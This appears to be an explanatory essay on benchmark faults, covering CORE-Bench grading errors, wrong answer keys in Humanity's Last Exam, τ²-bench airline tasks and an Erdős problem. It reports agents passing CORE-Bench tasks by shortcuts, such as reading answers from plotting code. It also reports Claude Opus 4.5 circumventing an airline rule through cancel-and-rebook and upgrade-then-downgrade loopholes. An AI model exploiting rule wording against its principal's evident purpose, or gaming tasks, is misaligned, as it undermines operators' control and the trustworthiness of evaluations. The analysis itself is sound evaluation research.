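A rough calculation shows that grading faults account for a larger share of recorded failures when an agent is more capable. Suppose 8 of 45 tasks have a fault that rejects every correct answer, and that an agent is equally likely to solve any task. An agent that can solve 20% of the tasks will lose one or two passes to the faults. Only about 4% of its roughly 38 recorded failures will be false rejections, so a person who reads a few of them will probably find only real mistakes. An agent that can solve 95% will have about ten recorded failures, and more than three-quarters of them will be false rejections.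 In the actual review, eight of ten failures were wrongly graded answers, which is close to this estimate.

Stronger agents also reached correct answers in ways that the team had not foreseen. Kapoor writes that Opus 4.5 often used a "correct but slightly distinct" technique, which the checker marked wrong. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give details of such cases in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a follow-up by the same team:

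- One paper's code reports an accuracy twice, unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure. The reference answer came from the figure, so an agent that read the text file failed.
- Another paper estimates a p-value from random samples. The script fixes the sequence of random numbers at the start, so an agent that runs only the relevant part draws different samples and gets a different value.
- In a third task, the answer read from a curve depends on whether the agent uses Python 3.12 or the older Python 3.6 that the original runs used.

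The first agent's answer is plainly correct. The second case is more debatable, because reproducing a result could reasonably mean running the whole script. The question left this open, and the team had no reason to think about it while agents were still failing to install the libraries.

The team could have found some of these faults without strong agents. The formula gives no margin when s is zero, and the team knew in 2024 that most of its answers did not vary. Submitting a rounded copy of each reference answer to the checker would have exposed the rounding problem before any agent attempted a task.

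### Shortcuts and the corrected benchmark

Nadgir and colleagues next examined the records of many more agent runs, including successful ones. They used a language model to flag suspicious cases, then read the flagged records and all the failures themselves. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks: seven had faulty grading, four were impossible to solve, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had a wrong reference answer. That answer gave the lowest value on a chart's vertical axis, but the question was about the highest.

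They also found 20 over-lenient tasks, four of them among the 15, where an agent could get the answer without reproducing anything. Siegel and colleagues had included at least one question per task that they thought nobody could guess, but an agent could still find the answer elsewhere. One task, for example, requires the agent to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the final chart. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a run in which GPT-5.4 opened the plotting program and read the labels from its code. Some of Opus 4.5's passes in December may have depended on shortcuts like this, so its real ability could be below 95%.

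An unexpected method can be hard to tell from a shortcut. Nadgir and colleagues accepted runs in which an agent executed only the code it needed, or wrote its own short program, as long as it really computed the result. They objected when the agent copied the answer from an existing file or got it by a trivial operation, such as counting the rows marked "TRUE" in a table. In those cases, they removed or edited the task.

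The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new. Its checker extends each interval at both ends by about one part in 100,000 under the default settings of the function the team used. It also accepts an unrounded answer when the reference answer is rounded, and several answers to a few questions that can reasonably be read in more than one way.

These changes handle tiny calculation differences, but they do not cover every case of rounding. For a reference answer of 96.124991, the extra tolerance is about 0.001, while an answer of 96.12 is off by about 0.005. The second change doesn't help either, because the agent's answer is the rounded one. Of 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified on the new benchmark, two still involved precision or rounding.

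A checker could instead round the more precise number to match the less precise one, so that 96.12 would pass. It would then have to require a minimum number of digits, or an answer of "96" would also pass. It would be simpler to state the required precision in the question. In a separate experiment on reproducing papers, Nadgir and colleagues told participants to report exact values without rounding.

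Answers given in words have the same problem. Mohl and colleagues found that the original checker rejected "light blue" for a line whose reference color was "blue", as well as the numerical code for a matching color. They tested two AI scanners for detecting unclear answer formats on several benchmarks. Together, the scanners caught an estimated 61% of the cases that human reviewers confirmed, so a benchmark may still have such faults even if the scanners find none.

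On the corrected tasks, the gap between the two scaffolds with Opus 4.5 also shrank from 36 percentage points to 8. Claude Code solved 35 of the 39 tasks and CORE-Agent solved 32. Better grading cannot account for the whole change, because the team had also replaced many tasks and used different settings, including time limits per task of 45 minutes for Claude Code and five hours for CORE-Agent. With the newer Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks and Claude Code solved 36.

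### Results on new papers

The team had kept a private set of tasks from other papers to use once an agent scored above 80%. Good results on these tasks would show that agents had not simply adapted to the public ones. Kapoor announced in December 2025 that the team would now use the private set.

Nadgir and colleagues have since reported results on CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), which covers mainly engineering and physics. It began as 30 tasks written at the same time as CORE-Bench Hard, so it is probably the private set, though they do not say so. They removed 17 tasks and added six, leaving 19. They then tested 12 combinations of OpenAI models and settings, all using OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold. Two combinations solved every task, and the lowest score was 84%.

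These results suggest that the high scores carry over to new fields, but the set is small. Even for a perfect score, the 95% confidence interval goes down to 83%. The team also removed five of the tasks after studying failures in 12 Codex CLI runs, probably the same runs that it scored. Removing faulty tasks is reasonable, but starting the search from failures tends to raise the scores. Nadgir and colleagues give no score on this set for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, the agent that led the team to declare CORE-Bench solved.

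## Humanity's Last Exam: wrong answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in 2025, when leading models were scoring above 90% on older exams. An HLE answer usually depends on the knowledge of the person who wrote the question, whereas CORE-Bench's team could get a reference answer by running a paper's code. Later reviewers found many of HLE's answers wrong or open to dispute.

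### How the organizers chose the questions

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) and supplied an answer and a worked solution for each. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question they accepted.

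A question went to human reviewers only if leading models failed it. The organizers' website gave each question to at least four models, including GPT-4o and o1. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered correctly, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

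In this test, GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the contributor's, and a mismatch counted as a failure. If the contributor was wrong and the models were right, the question passed the test as a hard one.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but their main job was to judge whether a question was precise, original and difficult enough. In the first round, they scored each question from 0 to 5 according to its level and how much revision it needed. A reviewer who doubted the answer could choose "unsure". Under the instructions, reviewers were to check that the answer was plausible, but they could skip this if they lacked the knowledge or would need more than five minutes to solve the problem. A typical review took three to five minutes. In a second round, organizers and selected reviewers picked the best questions using the earlier comments.

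The checker, a language model called o3-mini, cannot catch a wrong key either. Its instructions describe the key as "precise and unambiguous" and tell it not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This makes the marking consistent, but the key's accuracy depends on the contributor and a short review.

### FutureHouse's review

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, published a review of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the answers with published research. About 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading by that standard, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

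One of FutureHouse's examples is a question that asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists in Russia first produced that year. It is in the same column of the periodic table as helium and neon, which is presumably why the contributor counted it. But researchers have only ever made a handful of atoms, and each decays in about a thousandth of a second, so the Earth contained no oganesson for almost all of 2002. Chemists also predict that it would be solid at room temperature and fairly reactive, so it may be neither a gas nor noble.

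A chemist could reasonably answer radon, the rarest noble gas that occurs naturally, and the checker would mark that answer wrong. The question is hard for models mainly because the expected answer depends on an unusual reading of "noble gas" and "on Earth".

### The organizers' reply

Phan and colleagues had run two audits of their own, each on 200 questions. The auditors solved the questions in full, and the original contributors could contest the auditors' objections. After the first audit, the organizers removed or revised questions with faults like those it had found. From the second, they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

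After FutureHouse's criticism, the exam's developers also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They argue that this difference shows why questions need several reviewers and a reply from the contributor. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that supported the answer.

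This is a good reason to distrust a lone objection. But the contributors who replied had prizes and co-authorship at stake, and an auditor may defer to a confident specialist. Also, the 18% figure measures disagreement that remained after discussion, while the 29% figure measures conflict with published evidence.

The organizers also said that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm. They added that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, and that reviewers had mistakenly looked for proof that an option was true. Both explanations could justify individual answer keys, but they fit poorly with the exam's own requirement that answers be unambiguous and accepted by experts in the field.

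The version published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), keeps the 15.4% estimate. It also announces HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version for use once models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling". If 15.4% of the keys were wrong, a solver who answered every question correctly would score about 84.6%.

### Why failed questions collect wrong keys

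A question with a wrong answer key looks hard because even a perfect solver is marked wrong on it. Any procedure that selects questions solvers fail will therefore keep those with wrong keys while discarding many with correct ones.

Let e be the share of questions with wrong keys, and let p be the share of soundly keyed questions that a model answers correctly. Assume for now that the model fails every question with a wrong key. Its failures then have two sources:

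- wrong keys, which account for a share e of all questions;
- real mistakes on soundly keyed questions, which account for (1 − e)(1 − p).

The share of failures that come from wrong keys is therefore

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p)).

If 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, e = 5%. A model with p = 70% misses 285 of the 950 sound questions and fails all 50 with wrong keys, so the wrong keys make up about 15% of its 335 failures. A model with p = 95% misses only 47.5 sound questions on average, so the same 50 wrong keys make up about 51% of its failures. CORE-Bench's reviewers saw the same effect when a stronger agent exposed their grading faults.

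An evaluator doesn't know p, but under the same assumption the formula simplifies to e / (1 − s), where s is the model's recorded score. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on HLE. If we take the 15.4% disagreement rate as the share of wrong keys, wrong keys caused about 16% of its failures. ddxgz's *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates* reports that by mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 49.8% without tools. At the same rate of wrong keys, they would account for about 31% of its failures, and most of its failures would still be real mistakes.

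The same arithmetic applies to the filter used to build the exam. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%, passed it. If every question with a wrong key passed, the filter multiplied the share of wrong keys by about 5.4, so an error rate of 2% among submissions would have become 11% among the questions sent to reviewers. This estimate is rough because several attempts may have been versions of one question.

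ImageNet-Hard is a collection of pictures that earlier image-recognition models had trouble classifying. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates from human review that about 41% of the labels it checked in this collection were wrong. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of errors were on images with suspect labels.

### When a model reproduces the wrong key

The assumption that a wrong key always produces a failure is too strong. A model can share the contributor's misconception, guess the same option, or have memorized the key. Let r be the chance that it gives the keyed answer to a wrongly keyed question. The share of failures caused by wrong keys becomes

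e(1 − r) / (e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − p)).

With e = 5%, p = 95% and r = 20%, the share of failures that come from a wrong key falls from 51% to about 46%. In every 1,000 questions, ten wrongly keyed ones become false acceptances, which raise the score. If r is 100%, as it might be for a model trained on the published answers, no failure comes from a wrong key, so reading the failures won't reveal the errors in the key.

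A failure on a wrongly keyed question isn't always a false rejection, because the model may give a third answer that is also wrong. If the model in the first calculation would solve the wrongly keyed questions as often as the others, false rejections make up about 10% of its failures at p = 70% and about 49% at p = 95%. These percentages will change if the wrongly keyed questions are unusually easy or hard.

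The variable e can include any other fault that causes every correct answer to be marked wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates a model's real errors from grader errors, where the checker marks a correct answer wrong because it is written in a different form, and benchmark errors, where the question or reference solution is defective.

Auditors can save work by starting with the questions that models fail. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-language model, collected every benchmark question that at least one of its strongest comparison models missed, then had three leading models review each one. This narrows the search to the questions most likely to be faulty, but it misses a wrong key when all the comparison models give the same wrong answer as the key.

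Agreement between models can also be good evidence against a key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a test of 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder found that 63 of 69 disputed keys were wrong and that the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. A person still had to settle each case. The 63 errors are only 1.2% of the questions tested, but by the formula that rate would account for about 19% of the failures of a model with p = 95%.

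### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the most extensive correction of HLE so far. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and solution. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and internal experts assessed the results. For questions that seemed faulty but repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and another group of experts made the final choice.

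They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring, so the 1,143 revisions do not mean that 46% of the answer keys were wrong.

One clear error was in a question about the site of damage in a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves most of the eye's muscles. The answer in the key was the reticular formation, a network running through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

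Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the changes. The last two columns cover only questions with a revised wording or answer.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
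| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Scores rose by about 8 to 12 points, so the faulty questions had made every model look weaker. The models stayed in the same order apart from the tie between Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max.

The scores can also be used to estimate how many questions had faults that could affect marking. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the share of questions revised equals a model's gain on the whole exam divided by its gain on the revised questions. For GPT-5.2 this is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and the figure is the same for four of the other six models. Some of these revisions only repaired notation or wording, so the team replaced the keys for fewer than 26% of the text-only questions. The estimate excludes any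 wrong keys among the uncertain questions.

Before the corrections, models got between 8% and 20% of the revised questions right, so r is probably above zero. Some of these passes may come from questions whose wording changed but whose answer did not.

After the corrections, the revised questions were easier than the exam as a whole. Grok 4.1 answered 43.1% of them correctly, compared with 29.0% of the full exam. The selection effect would produce this gap, since a wrongly keyed question could pass the original filter without being hard. Another possible explanation is that some new keys favor answers that models tend to give, because Zhai and colleagues used models to suggest repairs and showed those models earlier model answers. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but does not remove it.

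### Questions on which experts disagree

Zhai and colleagues could not establish whether the 689 uncertain questions were valid. Some depend on unusual assumptions or on a source the reviewers lacked, and the experts still disagreed about others. Uncertainty was most common in physics, engineering and the humanities. In mathematics and biology, reviewers more often firmly concluded that a key was wrong. The number of uncertain questions partly reflects the reviewers' limits, because the team did not attempt repairs in fields where it could not reliably check the answers.

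When specialists dispute a question, it may be a mistake to accept only one answer. Suppose 60% of qualified specialists favor one answer and 40% favor another. A key with only the majority's answer marks 40% of them wrong, and a model that gives the minority's answer loses the point even if its argument is sound. Switching the key to the minority's answer would mark the other 60% wrong instead.

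One of the corrections in HLE-Verified shows how this can happen. The question concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A small draft model proposes the next piece of text, and a larger target model accepts it with probability

min(1, P_target / P_draft),

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models assign to that piece. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect when an engineer uses the same model in both roles as a test. The original key was "less than 1", because a graphics processor runs the two roles through different routines and gets slightly different probabilities. Zhai and colleagues changed the key to exactly 1, since identical models make the ratio equal to 1.

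The new key is right about the algorithm, but the contributor was right about real hardware, where any difference between the two sets of probabilities pushes the expected rate slightly below 1. An engineer who answers "just under 1" for this reason understands the method but would now be marked wrong. The question needs a phrase such as "ignoring rounding errors", or a key that accepts either answer with the right explanation.

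Clearer wording cannot settle every dispute. If a key rests on a contributor's unpublished experiment, a model that relies on the published evidence may give the best-supported answer and still be marked wrong. But the experiment may have exposed an error in the literature, so FutureHouse's test could also reject a correct key. Until other researchers can check the result, an evaluator can leave the question out of the main score, as Zhai and colleagues' separate category allows. The evaluator can instead report how experts disagree and give credit for each answer that a substantial group defends.

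## τ²-bench: an airline policy that allowed what it meant to forbid

τ²-bench measures how well AI agents serve customers while following a company's written policy. In one part of it, the agent works for an imaginary airline that doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights. When a customer asks for such a change, the grader expects the agent to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model found two ways to give these customers what they wanted. Anthropic described one of them as legitimate in its announcement of the model, and as contrary to the policy's apparent intent in the system card.

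### How the benchmark works

Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, created the benchmark. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier version, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives the airline's policy and tools for finding, booking, changing and cancelling flights. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see. The tools carry out many actions that the policy forbids, so the agent has to apply the rules itself.

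After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one the task's author expected. It also checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. If the right response is simply to refuse, the expected database is the original one, so an agent can pass by doing nothing and will fail if it upgrades a ticket, whatever its reasons.

This kind of grading works only if each task has a single right outcome. Yao and colleagues tried to ensure this by running tasks with GPT-4 Turbo and rewriting the customer's instructions wherever they found an ambiguity. Barres and colleagues also reviewed trial runs to find tasks with more than one solution. But as with CORE-Bench, trials with weak agents could miss solutions that stronger ones would find. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, solved 35.2% of the airline tasks.

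### Cancelling and rebooking

The central rule is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Opus 4.5's first workaround was to cancel the reservation and book a new one for the dates the customer wanted. The model reasoned that this was not a modification.

The policy does treat cancellation separately, but it has conditions of its own. If the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip, the agent may cancel when at least one of these is true:

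- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline has cancelled the flight;
- it is a business class flight;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

The benchmark's creators approve of cancelling and rebooking within 24 hours of the original booking, and Yao and colleagues use it as their main example of good service. A customer with a basic economy ticket to Los Angeles wants to fly to San Francisco instead. The agent explains that it cannot change the ticket, notices that the customer booked it 21 hours earlier, and offers to cancel it and book another. Real airlines work similarly. NerdWallet's *Basic Economy vs. Main Cabin* explains that US travelers can cancel within 24 hours without penalty, and that United customers can change a basic economy ticket only by cancelling it.

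If none of the four conditions holds, cancelling breaks both the policy's wording and its purpose. A list of the airline tasks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, gives the intended purpose of each task. In one, the customer falsely claims to have approval for a cancellation more than 24 hours after booking, and the agent should refuse.

Anthropic does not say whether Opus 4.5 checked these conditions before cancelling, so some of its cancellations may have been proper and others clear violations.

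### Upgrading before changing the flight

The second route starts from a different rule, under which "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights." Opus 4.5 noticed that it could upgrade the customer to economy and then change the flight, because the ban covers only basic economy. The model wrote in its reasoning, "This would be within policy!"

The policy's wording supports this, because it defines basic economy as a class "completely distinct" from economy. After the upgrade, the customer holds an economy reservation, which the agent may change. The customer must still pay any difference in price, and every flight in the reservation must move to the new cabin. The origin and destination must stay the same, so the upgrade would not have helped the customer who wanted to go to San Francisco.

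The phrase "without changing the flights" could mean that a customer may upgrade and keep the same flights, or that an upgrade is allowed only if the flights stay the same. Even under the stricter reading, the upgrade itself does not change the flights. The flight change comes afterward, as a separate step, and the policy has no rule about combining the two.

Anthropic adds that the model could downgrade the customer at the end. If the old and new flights both cost $120 in basic economy and $160 in economy, the customer pays $40 to upgrade and then changes the flight. A customer who stays in economy has paid $160 in total, the normal price of a ticket that allows changes. But if the agent then moves the customer back to basic economy, the policy requires a refund of the $40, so the customer has changed a basic economy flight for free.

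### The customer's side and the airline's side

A *loophole* is a way to follow a rule's wording while reaching a result its author meant to prevent. The system card uses this word for both routes and describes the upgrade as a "policy-compliant path to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent." Anthropic's announcement, which dave-engineer (2025) quotes, mentions only the upgrade and calls it an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution. It says the benchmark failed the model because the model's way of helping was "unanticipated", but adds that clever ways around intended constraints could count as gaming the rules in other contexts.

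The words "including basic economy" support the customer's side, since whoever wrote the rule on cabin changes considered these tickets and chose to include them. Real airlines also sell this kind of flexibility. The Points Guy describes a United flight that cost $119 in basic economy and $159 in standard economy. Passengers with the cheaper ticket could switch for $45, and The Points Guy suggests buying basic economy and upgrading only if plans change. An agent that offers the same option may be helping the airline make a sale.

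In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz sides with the customer. Mowshowitz expects a human representative who knows of the option to use it, and reports that representatives have done so in exactly this situation. Mowshowitz argues that the agent should follow the spirit of the airline's rules if explicitly told to, but that otherwise an airline that dislikes the result should "fix the rule".

The airline can reply that the agent works for the airline, and that an employee should not read a restriction so that it has no effect. If the agent can upgrade a ticket, change the flight and downgrade again, the ban on changes stops only customers whose agent hasn't thought of doing this. The same literal reading would undo the cancellation rules. A customer with a $120 basic economy ticket could pay $280 to move to a $400 business seat, cancel it as a business flight, and get the $400 back, since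 the policy includes no deduction. Anthropic reports no case of this, but the wording permits it as clearly as it permits the flight change.

The airline also has a reason to want consistency. Anthropic attributes the model's behavior to empathy for customers in difficulty. When one customer had to reschedule after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning. Many people would want a representative to make an exception in such a case. But if the agent looks for a way around the rules only when a customer seems upset, calm customers get worse treatment, and people have a reason to invent a tragedy. The effect can also be larger than when a human representative bends a rule, because a company may use the same model for all of its customers.

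Another line of the policy favors the airline. The agent must not provide "procedures not provided by the user or available tools". Read strictly, this would let the agent carry out an upgrade the customer requested but not suggest one. But it would also stop the agent from explaining most of the policy, so the authors probably meant only to prevent invented information.

The customer's argument is much stronger if the customer keeps the upgrade than if the agent reverses it. When the customer keeps it, the airline receives its normal price for a changeable ticket, though it may lose some customers who would otherwise have paid that price in advance. When the agent reverses it, the airline receives nothing for the change, and the ban has no purpose that anyone could plausibly have intended.

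### Whose purpose counts

When the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam gave the wrong site for a nerve injury, reviewers could use anatomy to correct the error without knowing what the question's contributor wanted. In the airline case, people can agree on the policy's text, the agent's actions and the final state of the database, but still disagree about whether the agent acted correctly.

The benchmark has two written rules, and they disagree about the upgrade. The agent sees a policy that allows it, but the grader uses an expected outcome that does not. If the benchmark's designers wanted to prevent flight changes by any route, the policy is over-lenient and the failing mark is right. If they overlooked the upgrade and would have allowed it, the expected outcome is over-strict and the mark is a false rejection. Calling the upgrade either a loophole or legitimate therefore assumes something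 about what the designers intended.

The expected refusal is only weak evidence of what the authors wanted, because they would have written the same answer key if they had never thought of the upgrade. At a real airline, somebody could ask the manager responsible for fares, but this airline is imaginary and has no such manager. The agent also has nobody to ask during the conversation, and it may transfer the customer to a human only if it cannot handle the request itself.

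The authors' intentions may not settle which answer is correct either, since the benchmark is supposed to represent work for real companies and their customers. Some companies would gladly sell an upgrade, and others would want the agent to refuse. An evaluator therefore needs a way to decide whose purpose counts before marking the answer.

Letting another AI model decide does not avoid this choice. Mowshowitz asked several models about the case. Opus 4.5 found it difficult but leaned toward helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline, Gemini most firmly. His questions were informal, but the answers suggest that an AI judge's verdict could depend on which model the evaluator picked.

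### A clearer policy

Anthropic also tried a more explicit policy, which explained that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification, not just a direct one. With this wording, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic gives no figures for the experiment, including how many conversations it covered.

The result suggests that the model would follow the airline's purpose once that purpose was clear, and that it had not been ignoring a restriction it interpreted as covering every route. This behavior is less worrying than continuing to evade a rule after its purpose is clear. However, the information the model had under the original policy already suggested that the airline would object, and the model went ahead anyway.

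Anthropic advises companies to write policies precisely, particularly when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one way of reaching it. A list of forbidden methods covers only those its author thought of, while a statement of purpose can also cover methods nobody foresaw. For example, a ban on upgrading before changing a flight would still allow the business class refund.

A statement of purpose can also be too strict. Taken literally, a ban on every path to a modification would forbid cancelling and rebooking within 24 hours, which Yao and colleagues present as good service, so the policy's author would have to write an exception. An agent would also need to distinguish a forbidden way of changing flights from a customer's ordinary right to cancel one trip and buy another.

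### The corrected scores

Anthropic produced a corrected version of the airline tasks and tested three of its models on both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.1 points apart on the original tasks, but Opus 4.5 led by 10.4 points on the corrected ones. Opus 4.1 went from seven points behind Sonnet 4.5 to half a point ahead. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two points, so a 10.4-point lead comes from about five tasks. A few faulty tasks could therefore hide a real difference between models or create a false one.

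The loopholes account for an unknown part of the gain, because Anthropic corrected several faults in the setup and grading of tasks and does not report the effect of each correction. Opus 4.1 gained almost as much as Opus 4.5, although Anthropic describes the loophole behavior only in the newer model. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the other corrections.

It is also unclear which behavior was counted as correct in the corrected score of 87.8%. Anthropic says that its changes included "handling airline policy loopholes", which could mean accepting the upgrade or rewriting the policy to forbid it. Some of the new passes therefore went either to the disputed behavior or to refusals under clearer instructions.

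Anthropic had an interest in the corrections because its newest model gained the most from them. But it published both sets of scores, submitted the fixes to the benchmark's authors, and recommended against using the airline section to compare models or measure how well they follow a policy. Its scores are also hard to compare with other companies' because it used Opus 4.1 to play the customer and gave the agents extra instructions about known mistakes.

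### Later corrections by Princeton and Sierra

Researchers at Princeton University produced a cleaned version of the earlier τ-bench. It keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* listing. The other 24 have faults in their grading or specification. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others require actions that the policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight the customer has no right to cancel, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Some task descriptions are ambiguous, and some tasks are impossible because they involve dates in the past.

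An evaluator can show any of these faults, such as a wrong name or a date that has passed, without deciding whether the customer's purpose or the airline's counts. Removing the faulty tasks makes scores on the rest easier to trust, but only 26 remain, so each counts for almost four percentage points. The best agent in Princeton's listing scores 83.1% on them.

Sierra has since corrected the benchmark too. Barres gives March 18, 2026 as the release date of the new version, τ³-bench. Sierra's *τ-Bench* documentation lists more than 75 task fixes, which include removing incorrect expected actions, clarifying instructions and repairing impossible constraints. In its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, Sierra credits outside audits, especially Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified, and contributions from Anthropic and others. Neither summary mentions the cabin upgrade.

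Even after a task is corrected so that the policy and the expected outcome agree, an agent can lose points because the model playing the customer makes a mistake. Barres and colleagues had people review 100 airline conversations and found that the simulated customer made mistakes in 47. In 13 of those, the mistake prevented the agent from completing the task.

Some uses of the airline tasks depend less on these disputes. OpenRouter, which directs requests to companies that host models, runs the same models through different hosts on *τ²-Bench*. It uses the scores to find differences between hosts, not to rank the models' abilities. A task with a debatable answer can still serve this purpose because the same grader scores every host's copy of a model.

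## Erdős problems: formal statements that miss the intended question

A proof checker such as Lean leaves little doubt about whether a proof establishes the formal statement. But it can't compare that statement with the paper or conversation the problem came from, so it will accept a correct proof of a statement that differs from the intended question. Similarly, a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification describes what was intended.

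Many examples come from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. Erdős sometimes wrote unclearly, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, and AI developers were using it as an informal benchmark.

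### Problem 124

Problem 124 starts with several different whole numbers, all at least 3, called bases. Each base d has the powers 1, d, d², d³ and so on. If the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of these powers, with no power of any base used twice. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet the condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. One sum of their powers is 5 = 4 + 1.

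The problem appears in three of Erdős's publications. *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (1996), by Burr, Erdős and colleagues, gave the original version, which did not allow the power d⁰ = 1. Two problem collections that Erdős wrote alone, published the year after he died, left out this restriction.

Allowing the 1s makes the problem much easier, because it then follows from Brown's criterion. The criterion applies to a list of whole numbers in increasing order that starts with 1 and may contain repeats. If each number is at most one more than the sum of all those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries in the list, each used at most once.

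To apply the criterion, merge the powers of all the bases into one list. For 3, 4 and 7 it begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. Let x be the next entry. For each base d, the list so far contains the powers 1, d, …, dᵐ⁻¹, where dᵐ is at least x. These add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding the contributions of all the bases gives

sum so far ≥ (x − 1) × (sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1)) ≥ x − 1.

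So x is at most one more than the sum so far, as the criterion requires. Without the 1s, the sum is smaller by the number of bases, and the argument fails. For instance, the bases 3, 4 and 7 can no longer make 5. Whether they can make every sufficiently large number is a harder question. The version without the 1s also needs bases with no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

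In November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician, gave a Lean statement of the easier version to Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof within hours. The statement came from a collection maintained by Google DeepMind and also contained an unintended extra condition. The collection's paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), explains that Aristotle's proof did not rely on that condition.

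Lean users discussed the result in Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), an online thread. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wanted somebody who knew the problem to confirm the statement before anyone celebrated. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but that it was about as hard as a competition problem and did not address the 1996 version. Alexeev said that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, classed the problem as low-hanging fruit because a technical flaw in its description had made it unexpectedly easy.

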